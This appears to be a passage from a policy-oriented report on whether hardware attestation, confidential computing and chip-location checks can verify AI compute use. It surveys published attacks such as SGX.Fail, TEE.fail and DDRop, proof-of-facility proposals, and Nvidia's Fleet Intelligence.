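The measurement of a confidential virtual machine mainly describes its state at launch. Intel's processors also have registers that software can add to later. The security company CENSUS examined confidential virtual machines on Google Cloud and found some of these registers still at zero, because nothing in the start-up process had written to them. CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) also notes that the GPU must enter a "ready" state before it accepts work, but that the GPU's attestation report does not show this state.

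Gloria Z points out that a program may be present in the image and never run. An attacker who compromises the operating system after start-up can also replace programs or change settings that the launch measurement covered. A later report, even with a new nonce, would contain the same launch measurement and would not show these changes.

Runtime measurements do not fully solve the problem, because the software that takes them can be compromised. Meta was considering a design that would package each application separately inside the virtual machine and measure it there. This would make updates easier, because reviewers would not have to analyse the whole system again for each new application. But Hess and colleagues warned that if an application broke out of its package, it could make the machine issue false measurements and hide the breach.

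Control-flow attestation is meant to provide evidence about the running program. Before deployment, the verifier draws up a graph of the program. Each node is a basic block, a series of instructions that the processor executes in order, and each edge is a permitted move from one block to another. A trusted component on the device records which blocks the program enters as it runs. The verifier raises an alarm if the record contains a move that the graph does not allow. Ordinary attestation would miss such a move because the program's file is unchanged.

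*WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) extended this method to programs that use a GPU. Most of the team works at Nvidia. A GPU runs thousands of threads at once, and keeping a separate record for each would overwhelm the system. Nvidia's GPUs execute threads in groups of 32, called warps, whose members usually follow the same path through the code. WarpGuard keeps one record per warp, which cuts the volume of records by a factor of up to 32. It also records each launch of a GPU program, including the program's hash, the number of threads, and the place in the main program that launched it. The verifier could then detect an approved GPU program that ran at the wrong point.

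The researchers tested WarpGuard on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer for robots and similar devices. They reproduced a known attack that diverts a GPU program from its proper path, and the verifier detected it. They did not test substituted programs or altered launch settings, but argued from the design that WarpGuard would detect both. A person must inspect the prototype's launch records, and the prototype does not verify the path of the main program.

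Eight AI models ran 15.5 to 120 times slower with a record for every basic block, and 1.9 to 6.9 times slower with a record only for every function. If even the lowest of these figures applied to the site with 10,000 accelerators, the site would do the work of about 5,300. Confidential computing causes a much smaller slowdown. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a performance loss of about 1 to 3 per cent for well-configured inference (answering queries with a finished model) and 10 to 13 per cent for training on eight B200s.

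Better hardware could reduce the slowdown from tracing. Most of WarpGuard's slowdown comes from the general-purpose tools that insert the recording code. Some main processors have built-in tracing that slows programs by less than 5 per cent, but Lindenmeier and colleagues know of no publicly available equivalent for Nvidia's GPUs.

WarpGuard's trust assumptions are a bigger obstacle for a licensing office. The design treats the operating system, the GPU driver, Nvidia's CUDA software and the component that makes the records as trusted. It is meant to defend against someone who exploits a bug in the application, but a licensee who wanted to cheat would control all of the trusted software. The records also pass through GPU memory that the monitored program can access. The AI framework PyTorch can generate GPU programs during a run, and the method does not cover these because the verifier has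 no graph for them in advance. The prototype identifies GPU programs with FNV-1a, a fast 64-bit hash that is not collision-resistant, so a system meant to withstand a determined operator would need a stronger hash.

An unlicensed training run can also follow only permitted edges in its control-flow graph. Control-flow attestation would show that the approved training program ran as written, which is useful if the program itself enforces the limit. The launch records might help more, since the GPU programs and thread counts in them give some indication of how much work the chip did. Lindenmeier and colleagues did not test the records for that purpose.

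### Servers with many GPUs

A large model needs several GPUs, and the network that connects them adds software and settings to the trusted computing base. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) examines this network on an Nvidia B300 server with eight GPUs and two NVSwitch chips. On the previous generation, a customer using confidential computing who wanted several connected GPUs received the whole group, so no other customer shared the network. The B300 server can divide its GPUs among several customers, in partitions of one, two, four or eight.

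Fabric Manager, a program on the host, sets up the partitions before the customers' virtual machines start. In the tests, two customers' confidential virtual machines ran at the same time, and each saw only its own two GPUs. In a two-GPU partition, data moved between the GPUs at 510 gigabytes per second.

The customer could check the virtual machine's attestation, each GPU's attestation report and confidential mode, and the state of the network as seen from inside the virtual machine. But Yin and Wang found that the customer could not yet tie three things to the attestation evidence: the Fabric Manager program, its configuration, and the routing tables it loads into the switches. Those tables determine where traffic between the GPUs can go. The customer therefore has to trust the host for all three, although confidential computing is supposed to make that trust unnecessary.

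Yin and Wang did not demonstrate a leak through this gap, and the server encrypts traffic between GPUs in this mode. The routing tables still matter for a compliance check, because they are some of the best evidence of which chips could have worked together on one run. An inspector who cannot verify them has to rely partly on the operator's word about which chips were grouped together. The study also left out the networks between servers, which a run on a thousand chips would need.

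The researchers suggest moving Fabric Manager into a virtual machine that can produce its own attestation, signing the routing tables, and eventually attesting the interfaces between devices. The first two changes would make the network's software and settings part of the evidence. They think that, until then, providers should tell customers that they depend on the host.

### Making the measured code open to inspection

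Gloria Z looked at private AI services from Apple, WhatsApp, Google and Tinfoil, whose published designs share several defences against incomplete measurement. One is a minimal system image, which contains the core of the operating system, a start-up program and the application. It leaves out tools such as remote login that could alter the machine later, so reviewers have less code to read and an intruder has fewer tools to exploit. The image still needs a GPU driver, which is large.

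Tinfoil also measures its configuration file. The measurement covers the virtual machine's start-up command, which commits the machine to a particular file. A small boot program runs first, enforces the file's requirements and collects attestation reports from attached devices such as GPUs. It then adds the results to the report that the processor signs. In the training example, the file could fix the maximum number of steps, and raising it from 10,000 to a million would then change the measurement. The scheme still relies on the boot program being correct and on nobody compromising the system after that program has run.

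A measurement is of little use to an outsider who cannot connect it to source code. With a reproducible build, anyone can compile the published source and get an identical image, because the developers have fixed every tool and library by its hash. WhatsApp's images were not reproducible at the time of the audit, and changing a single instruction could have been enough to create a back door. Hess and colleagues believed that one Meta engineer could have added malicious code that even Meta's security staff would probably never have found.

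Meta has since automated its builds, tightened control over the components that go into them and moved towards publishing more of the source code. These changes make it harder for one employee to secretly add something to the image, but outsiders still cannot rebuild all of it. The changes therefore help Meta's security team more than they help an inspector who suspects Meta itself.

Reproducing a measurement can also be easier than reading the code behind it. CENSUS exactly matched one of the start-up registers on Google Cloud and reproduced the measurement of the virtual machine's firmware with Google's own tool. The match showed that the machine had started with the expected firmware, but outsiders still could not read all of the firmware's source.

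Public release logs also guard against an operator publishing one image for reviewers and running a different one. Phones running WhatsApp reject any image that is missing from Cloudflare's log. According to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), from a second independent audit, the log also holds hashes of the model's prompts. But phones have to check the log properly. Those running WhatsApp originally accepted entries from test logs that nobody monitored, and old entries remained valid after somebody found a flaw in the image.

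Cloudflare and Meta together could also rewrite the log's history, because no cryptographic link connects one version of the log to the next. Meta left this finding open and replied that an attack would need both companies to cooperate. That may be enough protection for a WhatsApp user, but a treaty body might not accept it, since both companies are American and one government could pressure both.

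Logs can also be slow to expose malicious code. The auditors judged WhatsApp by a standard of "eventual transparency", which allows such code to run for a while as long as somebody is likely to discover it in the end. This can deter a company that would lose customers after the discovery. Log entries for WhatsApp's virtual machines now expire after three weeks, and in that time the 10,000-chip site could perform 10^24 operations 18 times. A licensing office could still use the log to establish a violation afterwards, but to prevent one it would have to review each image before the operator ran it.

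### Deciding whether the code obeys the rule

Even with a complete measurement, a reproducible build and an honest log, somebody has to read the code and decide whether it complies. The WhatsApp audit took 12 engineer-weeks, plus five engineer-days to review the fixes, for a single service whose developers cooperated and provided the source code. The auditors did not review AMD's or Nvidia's firmware and drivers, and they did not fully analyse the open-source software that ran the model. They also recommended further reviews as the system changed, because their conclusions applied to the version they had seen.

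An office that licensed many operators would have to repeat this work for each program and each significant update, possibly without seeing everything. Only reviewers who have signed a confidentiality agreement may inspect WhatsApp's model weights, and a company training a new model would probably guard its methods at least as closely. Gloria Z is unsure whether this secrecy allows a proper audit. Weights are only numbers that the program multiplies, so a reviewer may not need to see them, but reasoning about the software with parts of it hidden could be too difficult.

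The reviewers would also need a rule precise enough to apply to code. Suppose an operator declares that a program only answers queries, but the program also makes small adjustments to the model's weights in response to user feedback. These adjustments are a form of training, and over many months on thousands of chips they could add up to a large number of operations. The office would have to decide whether those operations count towards the 10^24 limit, and whether each adjustment starts a new run or continues the old one.

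## SGX.Fail and TEE.fail: broken machines that passed attestation

A properly signed attestation report can be out of date for three reasons. Someone may have saved an old report and sent it again. The device may have changed after it took its measurements. Or the verifier may be using reference values and revocation lists that don't yet reflect a known flaw. A nonce prevents only the first of these.

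A nonce also doesn't show which machine answered. In *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026) studied services that exchange attestation evidence while setting up an encrypted connection, and found that an intermediary could forward the nonce to a genuine device elsewhere and pass off that device's answer as its own. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*, the researchers tested seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection, and none prevented this. Meta's private AI service for WhatsApp is among the affected systems, although Meta had added a nonce after its audit. The flaw has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10.

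Attestation can also miss changes made after measurement, because a relying party that follows NVIDIA's usual practice of attesting once, at start-up, may never check the machine again. Google's researchers found a flaw in TDX (Trust Domain Extensions), the feature of Intel's server processors that runs confidential virtual machines. The flaw could give the host a virtual machine's entire decrypted state, and CRN's *Intel* quotes the researchers as saying that this could happen after the virtual machine had completed attestation.

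In April 2026, a team at ETH Zurich showed a similar attack, called Fabricked, on AMD's processors. They switched a confidential virtual machine (VM) into debug mode after attestation, which let the host decrypt the VM's memory. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that the team could also forge attestation reports and needed no physical access to the server.

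### SGX.Fail: trusted status after a public flaw

The best-documented case of late revocation concerns SGX (Software Guard Extensions), an older Intel technology that protects part of a program, called an enclave, from all other software on the machine, including the operating system. In *SoK*, usually known as SGX.Fail, van Schaik, Seto and colleagues examined how well Intel's process for repairing SGX protected the products that relied on it.

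To repair a flaw, Intel first writes new microcode, the low-level instructions that control how the processor carries out a program. Computer manufacturers then put the microcode into an update for the BIOS, the firmware that starts the machine. Finally, Intel changes its attestation service so that machines without the update no longer receive the status "trusted". Until then, an unpatched machine can pass attestation even though its flaw is public.

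The researchers followed this process for a flaw called ÆPIC Leak, which could expose an enclave's secrets, including the keys that sign attestation reports. Most of the dates below come from their website, *How Stuff Gets eXposed*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 December 2021 | The discoverers of ÆPIC Leak report it privately to Intel |
| 9 August 2022 | The flaw becomes public |
| 1 October 2022 | The SGX.Fail team confirms that the flaw affects a blockchain called Secret Network and alerts its developers |
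| 4 October 2022 | Secret Network stops admitting new machines |
| 2 November 2022 | Secret Network readmits processor types without the flaw |
| 29 November 2022 | Intel's attestation service begins to require the fix on some machines |
| January 2023 | Intel extends the requirement to popular servers and desktops |
| 7 March 2023 | Intel's original deadline for the change |

Intel brought the date forward only after the SGX.Fail team reported its findings. Even so, 112 days passed between publication of the flaw and the first change to the attestation service, and exploit code was public during that time. A site with 10,000 accelerators could perform 10^24 operations about 97 times in 112 days.

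Secret Network processes users' transactions inside SGX enclaves to keep them private, and every participating machine held the same master key in its enclave. The researchers bought a server with the flaw, followed the network's ordinary instructions for joining, passed attestation and extracted the key. It could decrypt every private transaction since the network began. The researchers tested it only on their own transactions and later destroyed their copy.

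Secret Network could stop new machines from joining, but it couldn't undo any earlier theft. Anyone who had registered a vulnerable machine before 4 October could extract the key later, without contacting the network again. The developers estimated that 4 per cent of the machines registered by then were potentially vulnerable. The estimate excludes anyone who avoided leaving a registration record.

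The second product was PowerDVD, a program that plays ultra-high-definition Blu-ray discs and uses SGX to hide the keys that decrypt them. Intel's service correctly reported that some customers' machines were out of date, but PowerDVD accepted them anyway. Its maker, CyberLink, would otherwise have had to tell customers to update their BIOS before they could watch a film. The researchers took the attestation keys from an old machine and used them to sign reports for an imitation enclave. The service that issues disc keys accepted these reports as genuine and sent the keys.

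In the Secret Network case, Intel's verifier gave a vulnerable machine the wrong status. In the PowerDVD case, the verifier gave the right status, but the relying party ignored it. A licensing office could make this second mistake if it accepted outdated firmware to avoid disrupting licensed businesses.

### Why manufacturers delay revocation

Intel sometimes delays rejecting unpatched machines because their owners may have no update to install. SGX creates some of its keys before the operating system starts, so on the older machines in the study only a BIOS update could restore trusted status. Manufacturers have to test a BIOS update separately for each product, because a bad one can damage the motherboard. Owners usually have to install the update by hand.

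Van Schaik and colleagues measured how quickly six manufacturers fixed SGX flaws by downloading every BIOS update they could find from them. They identified about 173,000 microcode updates, and about 5,300 of these were the first to fix one of six SGX flaws on a particular product. The median manufacturer took 52 days after a flaw became public to release fixes for half of its products. HP took 25 days and Lenovo took 125.

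These figures probably understate the delay. The researchers assumed that every product they counted as patchable had received its patch by the end of the survey, and they could not see how many owners had installed one. Software makers usually release fixes much faster. In another study that van Schaik and colleagues cite, 78.8 per cent of software vulnerabilities had a fix by the day they became public.

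For three of the six flaws, Microsoft distributed the new microcode through Windows within a week of disclosure. These updates did not restore a machine's trusted status, because Windows loads the microcode too late during start-up. A machine running the newest microcode could therefore still fail attestation. Intel has since introduced a way for the operating system to update the attested version on newer SGX machines.

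A licensing office would face the same choice as Intel. If it rejected every accelerator with a newly published flaw, it might have to suspend thousands of lawful operators until the manufacturer released a fix. Allowing 52 days for updates would give a dishonest operator that long to exploit the flaw. Secret Network's response suggests a compromise in which the office stops registering new machines of the affected type while existing ones wait for the update. The office could also inspect the existing machines more often in the meantime.

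The office would have to reconsider old reports as well. Intel and the researchers who discovered ÆPIC Leak knew about it for eight months before the public did, and somebody else could have found it too. A report signed during those months might therefore prove less than the office believed. The office could review that report later only if it had kept the full version, including the firmware versions, and not just the verifier's overall true-or-false result.

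### TEE.fail: keys from fully updated machines

Patches and revocation can eventually deal with flaws like those in SGX.Fail. TEE.fail is harder to deal with because the affected machines were already up to date. Researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published it in October 2025. Chuang, Seto and colleagues report in *Poster* that they extracted attestation keys from Intel servers with the status "UpToDate", meaning that Intel considered them fully trusted. The results covered both SGX and TDX.

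The researchers bought the parts for the equipment second-hand for less than $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of a comparable setup at around $170,000. The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (Goodin, 2025) reports that one version of the equipment fits in a 17-inch briefcase, and that the attacker doesn't need to reconnect it after the attack.

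The failed assumption was that encrypted memory stays secret from someone who can observe the memory traffic. Intel's server processors use deterministic encryption, so storing the same data in the same place under the same key always produces the same encrypted result, and these repetitions reveal information about the data. Earlier versions of SGX, on personal computers, had stronger protection but could encrypt only a small amount of memory. Chuang and colleagues attribute the weaker protection to Intel's decision to raise the limit from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

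Someone with the key can use another computer to sign a report containing any measurements they like. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an overview by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, describes how the team forged a TDX report with nonsensical measurements, which still passed the standard checks at Intel's highest trust level. A careful attacker would copy the approved measurements instead, so the report would also match the reference values. A nonce wouldn't help, because the holder of the key can sign a new one at any time.

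The result for AMD was narrower. Chuang and colleagues extracted an encryption program's signing keys, not AMD's attestation keys, from a confidential virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 processors. These processors have a feature that hides encrypted memory from the host's software, but it does not protect against someone with physical access.

TEE.fail followed two similar attacks from September 2025, WireTap and Battering RAM, which worked on servers with older DDR4 memory. eSecurity Planet's *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness* compares their costs. In a fourth attack, described in *DDRop* (2026), De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues used a small circuit board that takes minutes to install and works at the full speed of current DDR5 memory. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* puts its cost at under $200.

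| Attack | Published | Cost of equipment | Main result on Intel servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | Under $50 | Access to SGX memory, which can expose attestation keys |
| WireTap | September 2025 | About $1,000 | SGX attestation keys extracted |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Under $1,000 | Attestation keys extracted from fully updated SGX and TDX servers |
| DDRop | September 2026 | Under $200 | TDX attestation reports forged |

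DDRop works because the processor can confirm that the data it reads from memory is encrypted, but not that it is the latest version. The attack resembles replaying an old attestation report, except that the outdated item is a piece of memory. The relying party's nonce doesn't prevent it, because the nonce applies only to the report. De Meulemeester and colleagues could also interfere with protected virtual machines on AMD servers, though SC Media describes the effect there as more limited.

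### A genuine GPU report from the wrong computer

TEE.fail also affected Nvidia's GPU attestation, although Chuang and colleagues did not extract a key from a GPU. They tested dstack, a software kit for running applications in confidential virtual machines, some of which use Nvidia GPUs. Two applications, one for writing and running code and one for chatting with a language model, passed Nvidia's attestation even though they ran without any hardware protection.

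The researchers used the key they had extracted to forge the report for the Intel virtual machine, then paired it with a genuine report from a GPU in a different computer. According to Goodin, this worked because Nvidia's attestation reports are not tied to a specific virtual machine. The researchers had borrowed the GPU report and wrote that "we don't even own a GPU to begin with".

Nvidia's verifier correctly established that a genuine GPU with approved firmware had signed the report, but the user wrongly inferred that this GPU was processing their data. The user couldn't have discovered the mistake from Nvidia's token, because none of its claims identifies the server or virtual machine that presents the report.

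This attack matters relatively little to a licensing officer who only wants to know which chips exist. The GPU's unique identifier still comes from a key inside the GPU, so the officer can match it to a chip on the list. Nvidia's token doesn't establish which building the GPU is in, even without the attack.

The damage is much greater if the officer relies on the confidential virtual machine to learn what the chip is doing. Suppose an operator has registered a GPU and agreed to run only an approved program for answering queries. The operator could forge a report that shows the approved program running in a confidential virtual machine and attach the GPU's genuine report, while the GPU trains an unlicensed model on an ordinary machine. Both reports would pass the officer's checks and appear to belong together.

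The same problem affects designs in which one measured program checks all the other machines, as in WhatsApp's service. The operator could imitate that program and approve machines it never checked. According to Goodin, Meta said its WhatsApp system has additional protections that would stop a TEE.fail attacker from impersonating its servers, but did not dispute that the attack could extract secrets from the AMD processors Meta uses.

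To tie the GPU to the virtual machine, the processor and the GPU would have to authenticate each other over the connection between them, and the evidence would have to record that they had done so. Including the virtual machine's identity in the nonce wouldn't be enough, because a GPU in another computer could sign the same nonce. Even with mutual authentication, an operator with a stolen processor key might be able to impersonate the processor.

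### Physical attacks and the makers' threat models

Intel and AMD responded to the attacks by saying that their threat models, which define the attackers a product is meant to resist, do not include someone who tampers with a running server's memory. Intel had taken this position after WireTap and Battering RAM, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) reaffirmed it after the newer attack. The affected processors include Intel's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD does not plan to provide mitigations.

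Intel did not plan to assign WireTap or Battering RAM a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, because it considers the attacks out of scope. Sardar and colleagues also list TEE.fail without a CVE. A licensing office that relied on the catalogue to decide when a processor was unsafe could miss some of the most relevant attacks. Nvidia told Goodin that physical controls reduce the risk to GPUs, and promised more details once the researchers had published.

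The makers have not always been clear about the exclusion. Goodin found that Nvidia had claimed its technology protects against "anyone with physical access to the servers". More than a dozen other organisations had made similarly confusing or incorrect statements. A government official who read only this marketing could reasonably conclude that attestation is reliable even when the owner is hostile.

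The exclusion makes sense for a typical cloud customer, who worries mainly about other customers, hackers and individual employees of the cloud company. The company can keep most of these people away from the hardware. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes Google's data centres as having armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control. An attacker there would have to bring in the equipment, attach it to the right machine and leave without a guard or colleague reporting it.

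The cloud company also has a commercial reason to protect its customers. The same overview quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google, as arguing that "one whistleblower destroys your multi-billion dollar business". Stronger memory encryption would make servers more expensive or slower for everyone. Intel told Goodin that a full defence would involve significant trade-offs in total cost of ownership, and a customer who already trusts the data centre's physical security may not want to pay for it.

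An inspected operator who owns the building can get around most of these protections. The guards work for the operator, who also controls the servers' operating systems and can take as long as necessary. The operator doesn't need equipment that fits in a briefcase, because there is nobody to hide it from. An employee might still report the attack, but that could be much riskier if the government had ordered it.

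The $1,000 cost would hardly deter such an operator, since a training run of 10^24 operations costs around a million dollars. The licensing office could make the attack more laborious by registering one processor in each server and accepting only that processor's key. An operator who wanted to divert 100 GPUs, at eight per server, would then need 13 keys. The Ritual engineer estimates that a TEE.fail attack takes about 15 minutes, so obtaining all 13 would take a few hours.

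Blockchain networks have faced a version of this problem because many let strangers join with their own machines and earn money. In WireTap, researchers used a forged report to join Secret Network's test network and obtain its master key. TEE.fail showed that a dishonest participant in BuilderNet, a network that assembles blocks of Ethereum transactions, could read confidential orders and profit from them. Both teams ran their tests on separate copies of the targets' systems.

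According to the Ritual engineer's overview, every network that published a response either already restricted who could join or began to afterwards, and none said it would keep admitting anyone with a valid attestation report. In the closest precedent for attesting hardware in an adversary's hands, these networks therefore ended up checking the hardware's owners as well as the hardware.

### Proof that a machine is in a trusted facility

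Under the makers' position, relying parties have to find out whether the server is physically secure. Intel advises them to understand the physical protection of the platforms they trust, but ordinary attestation doesn't give them that information. Daniel Genkin, one of the TEE.fail researchers, told Goodin that a user cannot check whether a server is in a reputable facility or "an attacker's basement".

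Google publishes the firmware for Google Cloud's confidential virtual machines, so anyone with a suitable Intel server can download and run it. The Ritual engineer notes that their TDX report looks exactly like one from Google's data centre, because Google does not sign any statement connecting the processor to its buildings.

Some researchers propose adding such a statement, an idea that Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach (2026) call Proof of Cloud in *Mind the Gap*. It would let a remote user check cryptographically that the server belongs to a data centre run by a known company. The paper compares two designs, one of which is Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement.

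1. The cloud company collects the unique identifiers of its servers as they pass through the supply chain.
2. When the company installs a server, the server generates a platform identity, which stays the same until somebody performs a factory reset.
3. The company signs a statement that this platform identity belongs to its inventory.
4. The server's hardware includes the platform identity in every attestation report from its confidential virtual machines.
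5. The verifier checks that the identity in the report matches the one in the signed statement.

*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek et al., 2025) introduced the other design, Data Center Execution Assurance. The design uses a second security chip in the server, a TPM, whose certificate comes from the infrastructure owner. The TPM and the processor both record measurements of the virtual machine's start-up, and the verifier checks that they agree. The verifier also sends both chips challenges with a time limit, so anyone who forwards a challenge to a distant machine will probably respond too late.

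On servers that a customer rents without the cloud company's software, the design with the TPM also measures the hypervisor, which Intel's design leaves out. The TPM design is harder to integrate, though. Both designs rely on the company that runs the facility to keep the hardware physically secure. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach give the example of a dishonest operator who removes an endorsed server from the building. The server can keep producing valid proofs elsewhere until the endorsement expires or the company updates its inventory.

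The draft standard for Intel's design, *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), sets no maximum validity period for an endorsement, and Intel's software for creating endorsements defaults to five years. The draft has no built-in way to revoke a single endorsement, so Bronk and colleagues recommend short validity periods and a factory reset after a change of owner. The reset gives the server a new identity that no longer matches the old endorsement.

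The endorsement also identifies the server's owner, not its address. This can help a cloud customer who wants to know that a server belongs to Microsoft, but a licensing office already knows who the licensee is. If the licensee signs endorsements for its own servers, the office learns only that the licensee vouches for itself.

The draft allows one party to sign an endorsement for a server that another party owns. An inspector could use this to record each server during a visit and sign an endorsement that lasts until the next visit. Later reports would show that the same registered processor was responding, but not that it was still in the same room or that nobody had attached anything to its memory since the inspector left. The office would need seals, cameras or frequent visits to check those two things.

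A group of companies also called Proof of Cloud already uses witnesses to confirm that a particular provider controls particular processors. The Ritual engineer doubts that this method can cover large numbers of machines, because the witnesses must verify each processor separately. The site with 10,000 accelerators would have 1,250 servers if each held eight. A team of inspectors could probably check that many, but repeating the work every few weeks would be expensive.

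### What has been fixed by late 2026

Manufacturers have patched most of the flaws that software or firmware updates can fix. Intel finished its changes for ÆPIC Leak in early 2023 and has patched the TDX flaw that Google's team found, along with four others. AMD has issued firmware updates for Fabricked, which the ETH Zurich team reported in August 2025. The relying party still has to check that each machine has the update. For the relay problem in encrypted connections, Sardar and colleagues recommend that services exchange attestation evidence after setting up the connection, and the IETF is working on a standard.

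The physical attacks remain possible on existing servers. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot change the memory encryption of current processors through a microcode update, so a complete fix would require new hardware. Newer Xeon processors have an optional mode that checks memory integrity. Intel says this mode gives additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM, but doesn't claim the same for WireTap or TEE.fail. When DDRop appeared in September 2026, Intel and AMD again replied that attacks requiring physical access were outside their threat models.

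Nvidia's GPU report is not tied to the virtual machine that presents it, and Chuang and colleagues did not identify a fix. They recommend checking where servers are, or accepting only specific processors in secure locations. An office could apply that advice to GPUs by recording which GPU belongs in which server, but it would need an inspection to confirm the pairing and a way to detect later changes.

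Proof of facility is at an early stage. Intel's design is still a draft, last revised in July 2026. *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, a post by Benny_Intel on Intel's forum, announced the first version of the software, which extracts the platform identities that an endorsement needs. Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds already sign statements that tie a virtual machine to their own infrastructure, but a government has less reason to trust such a signature if a rival could compel the company to provide it. The Ritual engineer reported in 2026 that Google was working on something similar and that nobody had announced an equivalent of Intel's design for AMD's processors.

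Researchers are also working on chips that recreate their keys from tiny physical variations in the silicon, unique to each chip, instead of storing the keys. The engineer expects the development programme for one such signing chip to take four years.

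## Nvidia Fleet Intelligence and US export audits

US export rules depend on where an accelerator is and who controls it, and Nvidia's attestation token doesn't include either. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI accelerators) outside the United States to use a monitoring tool called Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia says they can use the tool to verify the identity and location of their chips in audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls.

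The tool already covers more than 100,000 data centre GPUs. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cautions against reading this figure as a share of all Nvidia GPUs in use, because Nvidia did not give a total. Nvidia also did not say when the requirement starts or which chip models it covers. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, the company has not disclosed any penalties for providers that don't comply.

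Nvidia has leverage over these providers because it can favour some customers when chips are scarce. It had already begun to require cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol in Fleet Intelligence to become official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Partners get preferred access to Nvidia's chips. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, quotes a sales executive at a US supplier with customers in Malaysia, who said the company would certainly adopt the tool if doing so helped it get approval.

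### How the tool checks a GPU

Fleet Intelligence is mainly a maintenance tool. It helps owners of many GPUs find the ones that are overheating, failing or idle, and Nvidia offers it for free. It also includes an integrity check.

1. The operator installs an agent, a small program, on each server that houses GPUs.
2. The agent gets signed measurements from each GPU and sends them to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service.
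3. The service returns a pass or a fail to Fleet Intelligence.
4. The operator sees the result on a dashboard and can download an inventory report that lists the GPUs with their current integrity status.

Fleet Intelligence's attestation check runs once a day or whenever the operator requests it, and works on Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs. Fleet Intelligence can monitor the health of older Hopper GPUs but does not attest them, so a site with 10,000 H100s could be fully enrolled and have no integrity verdicts from it. An H100 can still produce an attestation report through Nvidia's ordinary service. An auditor told that Fleet Intelligence covers a site therefore needs to ask which generation of chips the site has.

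The agent also streams other data to Nvidia's cloud, including power consumption, temperature, utilisation and the state of the connections between GPUs. Utilisation could help an authority enforce a limit of 10^24 operations, because it indicates how hard the chips worked and for how long. But Nvidia describes signatures only for the attestation measurements, so an operator who controls the server could presumably change the other data.

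Nvidia has published the agent's source code and says the agent only reads data and does not alter the server's configuration. Customers can use the code to check what they are sending to Nvidia. It is less useful to an auditor, who cannot tell from it whether the operator is running the published version.

Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer that uses the software, and Nvidia describes the audit function as a tool for customers. As in the passport model, an operator could therefore choose what to show BIS, by leaving some servers out of the inventory report or editing the file after downloading it. An auditor would do better to get the results directly from Nvidia's service and compare them with Nvidia's sales records.

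### Location from signal delay

Attestation can help to locate a chip if the verifier also measures how quickly the chip answers. The method relies on landmark servers, which are trusted computers at known places. A landmark server sends a nonce to the chip, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server records the time that the exchange took. The signature shows which chip answered. The time puts an upper limit on the chip's distance:

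d_max = v × t / 2

where v is the speed of the signal and t is the time for the round trip. The division by two is necessary because the signal travels in both directions.

Light travels through ordinary optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. Radio links and some newer fibres carry signals at nearly the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 km per second. An authority that suspects the operator of using such a link should assume the higher speed, which raises the limit to 1,500 km.

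| Round trip | Maximum distance in ordinary fibre | Maximum distance at the speed of light |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 100 km | 150 km |
| 5 ms | 500 km | 750 km |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | 3,000 km |

Suppose an exporter has a licence to send a GPU to Johor, in southern Malaysia, and a landmark server sits across the strait in Singapore. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore. If the GPU answers the server within 10 milliseconds, an export officer can rule out Hainan and the Chinese mainland, because even light could not make the round trip in that time. The officer still cannot tell whether the GPU is in Johor, in Singapore or on a nearby Indonesian island.

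The chip is usually much closer than the limit, because cables rarely run in a straight line and network equipment adds delays. The time the chip takes to sign also counts, and each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the limit in fibre. The verifier could subtract the usual signing time, but if somebody had extracted the key, a faster processor could sign in less time and appear closer than it was.

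Several landmark servers give a better estimate than one, because the chip must lie within the distance limit for each of them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* describes a system with a dozen or more servers and puts its median accuracy at about 60 miles (97 km). Voltgrid News reports that researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) put the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, which is too coarse to distinguish neighbouring data centres reliably. The first figure is a median and the second a best case, so they are not directly comparable, but both are adequate for most questions about which country a chip is in. A data centre close to a border would be harder to place, because the landmark server would have to be nearby and the network fast.

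An operator can delay a chip's answer but cannot make the signal travel faster than light, so the operator can raise the estimate of how far away the chip could be but cannot lower it below the true distance. This is an advantage over GPS satellite navigation, whose signals are easy to fake and too weak to get through the walls of data centres, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. *Location Verification for AI Chips* says the delay method is much less precise than GPS but precise enough for export enforcement.

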